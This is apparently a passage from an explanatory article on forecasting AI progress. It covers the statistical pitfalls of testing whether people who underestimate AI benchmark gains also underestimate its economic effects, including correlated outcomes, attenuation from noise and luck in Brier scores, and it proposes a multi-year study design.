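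Adding more tests helps little if their outcomes are correlated. Ten independent outcomes would all be above their medians 1 time in 1,024, but if half of their variation were shared, this would happen 1 time in 11. In that case, even an unlimited number of tests from the same year would measure the panel's average bias no better than two independent tests.

The pace of AI progress, which affects all the forecasts, can also make individuals look accurate when they are only optimistic. Suppose three forecasters predict the score on a test, and the actual score is 70%.

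| Forecaster | Score forecast | Revenue forecast | Miss on score | Miss if revenue is $40bn | Miss if revenue is $15bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | $20bn | 30 points | $20bn | $5bn |
| Middling | 50% | $25bn | 20 points | $15bn | $10bn |
| Optimistic | 60% | $30bn | 10 points | $10bn | $15bn |

If revenue is $40 billion, the people who forecast the test result best also forecast revenue best, and the sizes of their errors on the two are perfectly correlated. The same forecasts give a perfectly negative correlation if revenue is $15 billion. A year in which AI beats almost everyone's expectations would make benchmark accuracy look like an excellent guide to economic accuracy, but it would show only that optimists were optimistic about both. To distinguish skill from optimism, researchers also need outcomes that fall short of the optimists' forecasts.

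### How noise hides a real link

When there are few questions, the opposite mistake is also possible, because noise in people's errors can hide a real link. A person's error on one question depends partly on accidents, such as misreading the question or happening to have seen a news story about it. Statisticians describe the remaining consistency as reliability, which is the correlation between people's average errors on one set of questions and on another similar set. Noise shrinks a correlation by a predictable amount, called attenuation:

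observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark errors × reliability of economic errors)

Suppose a single question has a reliability of 0.2. If the questions are all equally related, the average of four has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of sixteen has 0.8. Suppose also that the true correlation between people's benchmark and economic errors is 0.6, which would be strong. In a study with four benchmark questions and one economic question, the observed correlation would average 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.19. With 100 people, a correlation has to be about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss the link more often than not. With sixteen questions of each kind, the observed correlation would average 0.48.

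Attenuation also affects the XPT result. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the beliefs about risk had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to just under that threshold. Those reliabilities are guesses, but if they are roughly right, correlations close to zero don't rule out a moderate link.

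Accuracy scores are especially noisy. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated tournaments with forecasters of differing skill and found that even 100 questions were too few to separate skill from luck. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster is always wrong by ten percentage points, answering 40% or 60% at random, and has an expected score of 0.26. The worse forecaster still gets the better score about one time in seven, so in a tournament with 100 such people, about 14 would finish ahead of the perfect forecaster. With only 38 questions, the number resolved in the XPT, about 31 would.

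Some people do forecast better than others, and superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row. But the four AI results in the XPT or the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are too few to show who forecasts AI well. Signed errors are less noisy than accuracy scores for comparing individuals, because an unlucky outcome shifts everyone's signed error by the same amount.

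### A test that would work

A good test would follow the same few hundred people for several years. Each year, they would give quantile forecasts for a dozen or more benchmark questions and as many economic ones, all resolving within about a year. LEAP already has enough people, but most of its economic questions concern 2030 or later.

For each answer, the researchers would find the outcome's percentile in the forecaster's distribution and subtract 50. An outcome at the 80th percentile would count as +30 and one at the 20th as −30. They would reverse the sign where a lower number means a larger effect of AI. A forecaster with very narrow ranges would get extreme values, so the researchers would also have to check whether overconfidence was producing the result.

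Next, they would subtract the average error of the person's group on that kind of question in that year. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as the pace of AI or an outdated starting figure. It also prevents differences between groups from being mistaken for a link between individuals' errors. Suppose two experts have benchmark and economic errors of (10, 20) and (20, 10), and two members of the public have (30, 40) and (40, 30). The correlation across all four is +0.6, but within each group it's −1. This could easily happen in LEAP, where the public expected less than the experts on both kinds of question.

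Finally, the researchers would average each person's remaining errors and correlate the benchmark averages with the economic ones. They could estimate the reliability of these averages by comparing each person's errors on one half of the questions with their errors on the other half. They should also include questions about other subjects, such as batteries or inflation, because a person who gives low forecasts for everything would otherwise appear to underestimate AI in particular.

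Asking each person more questions greatly reduces the number of people a study needs. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study with sixteen questions of each kind and the reliabilities above would need about 134 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With four benchmark questions and one economic question, it would need about 870.

This test would show whose economic forecast to raise but not how far to raise the panel's median, because subtracting each year's average removes any error the whole panel shares. Researchers would have to compare the yearly averages to find out whether years with large benchmark errors also have large economic errors, and five years would give them only five observations. They could then estimate a correction from the early years and check whether it improved later economic forecasts.

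A link between the two errors over one year might not hold over longer periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and records of how well different types of forecaster do. But it calls extending such methods to long-range questions "an open problem". Someone with a good record on next year's AI revenue may be no better than others at forecasting GDP growth in the late 2040s.

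Karger and colleagues also asked their participants for short-term forecasts, including US GDP growth over the year to the end of 2026 and the revenue of the largest AI company at that date. They gave participants a short quiz on AI's abilities at the time, such as whether the longest software tasks AI could usually complete took people minutes, hours, days or weeks. The outcomes should be known in 2027, and researchers could then check whether participants who underestimated existing AI also underestimated revenue and growth.

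On the revenue question, however, nearly everyone may turn out to have forecast too low, which would again make it hard to tell skilled forecasters from optimistic ones. The chart shown to participants gave OpenAI's revenue as $10 billion in June 2025, less than a sixth of Anthropic's reported revenue about a year later.

The XPT's next large set of results is due in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use it to study whether people who were accurate over the short run are also accurate five to eight years ahead.
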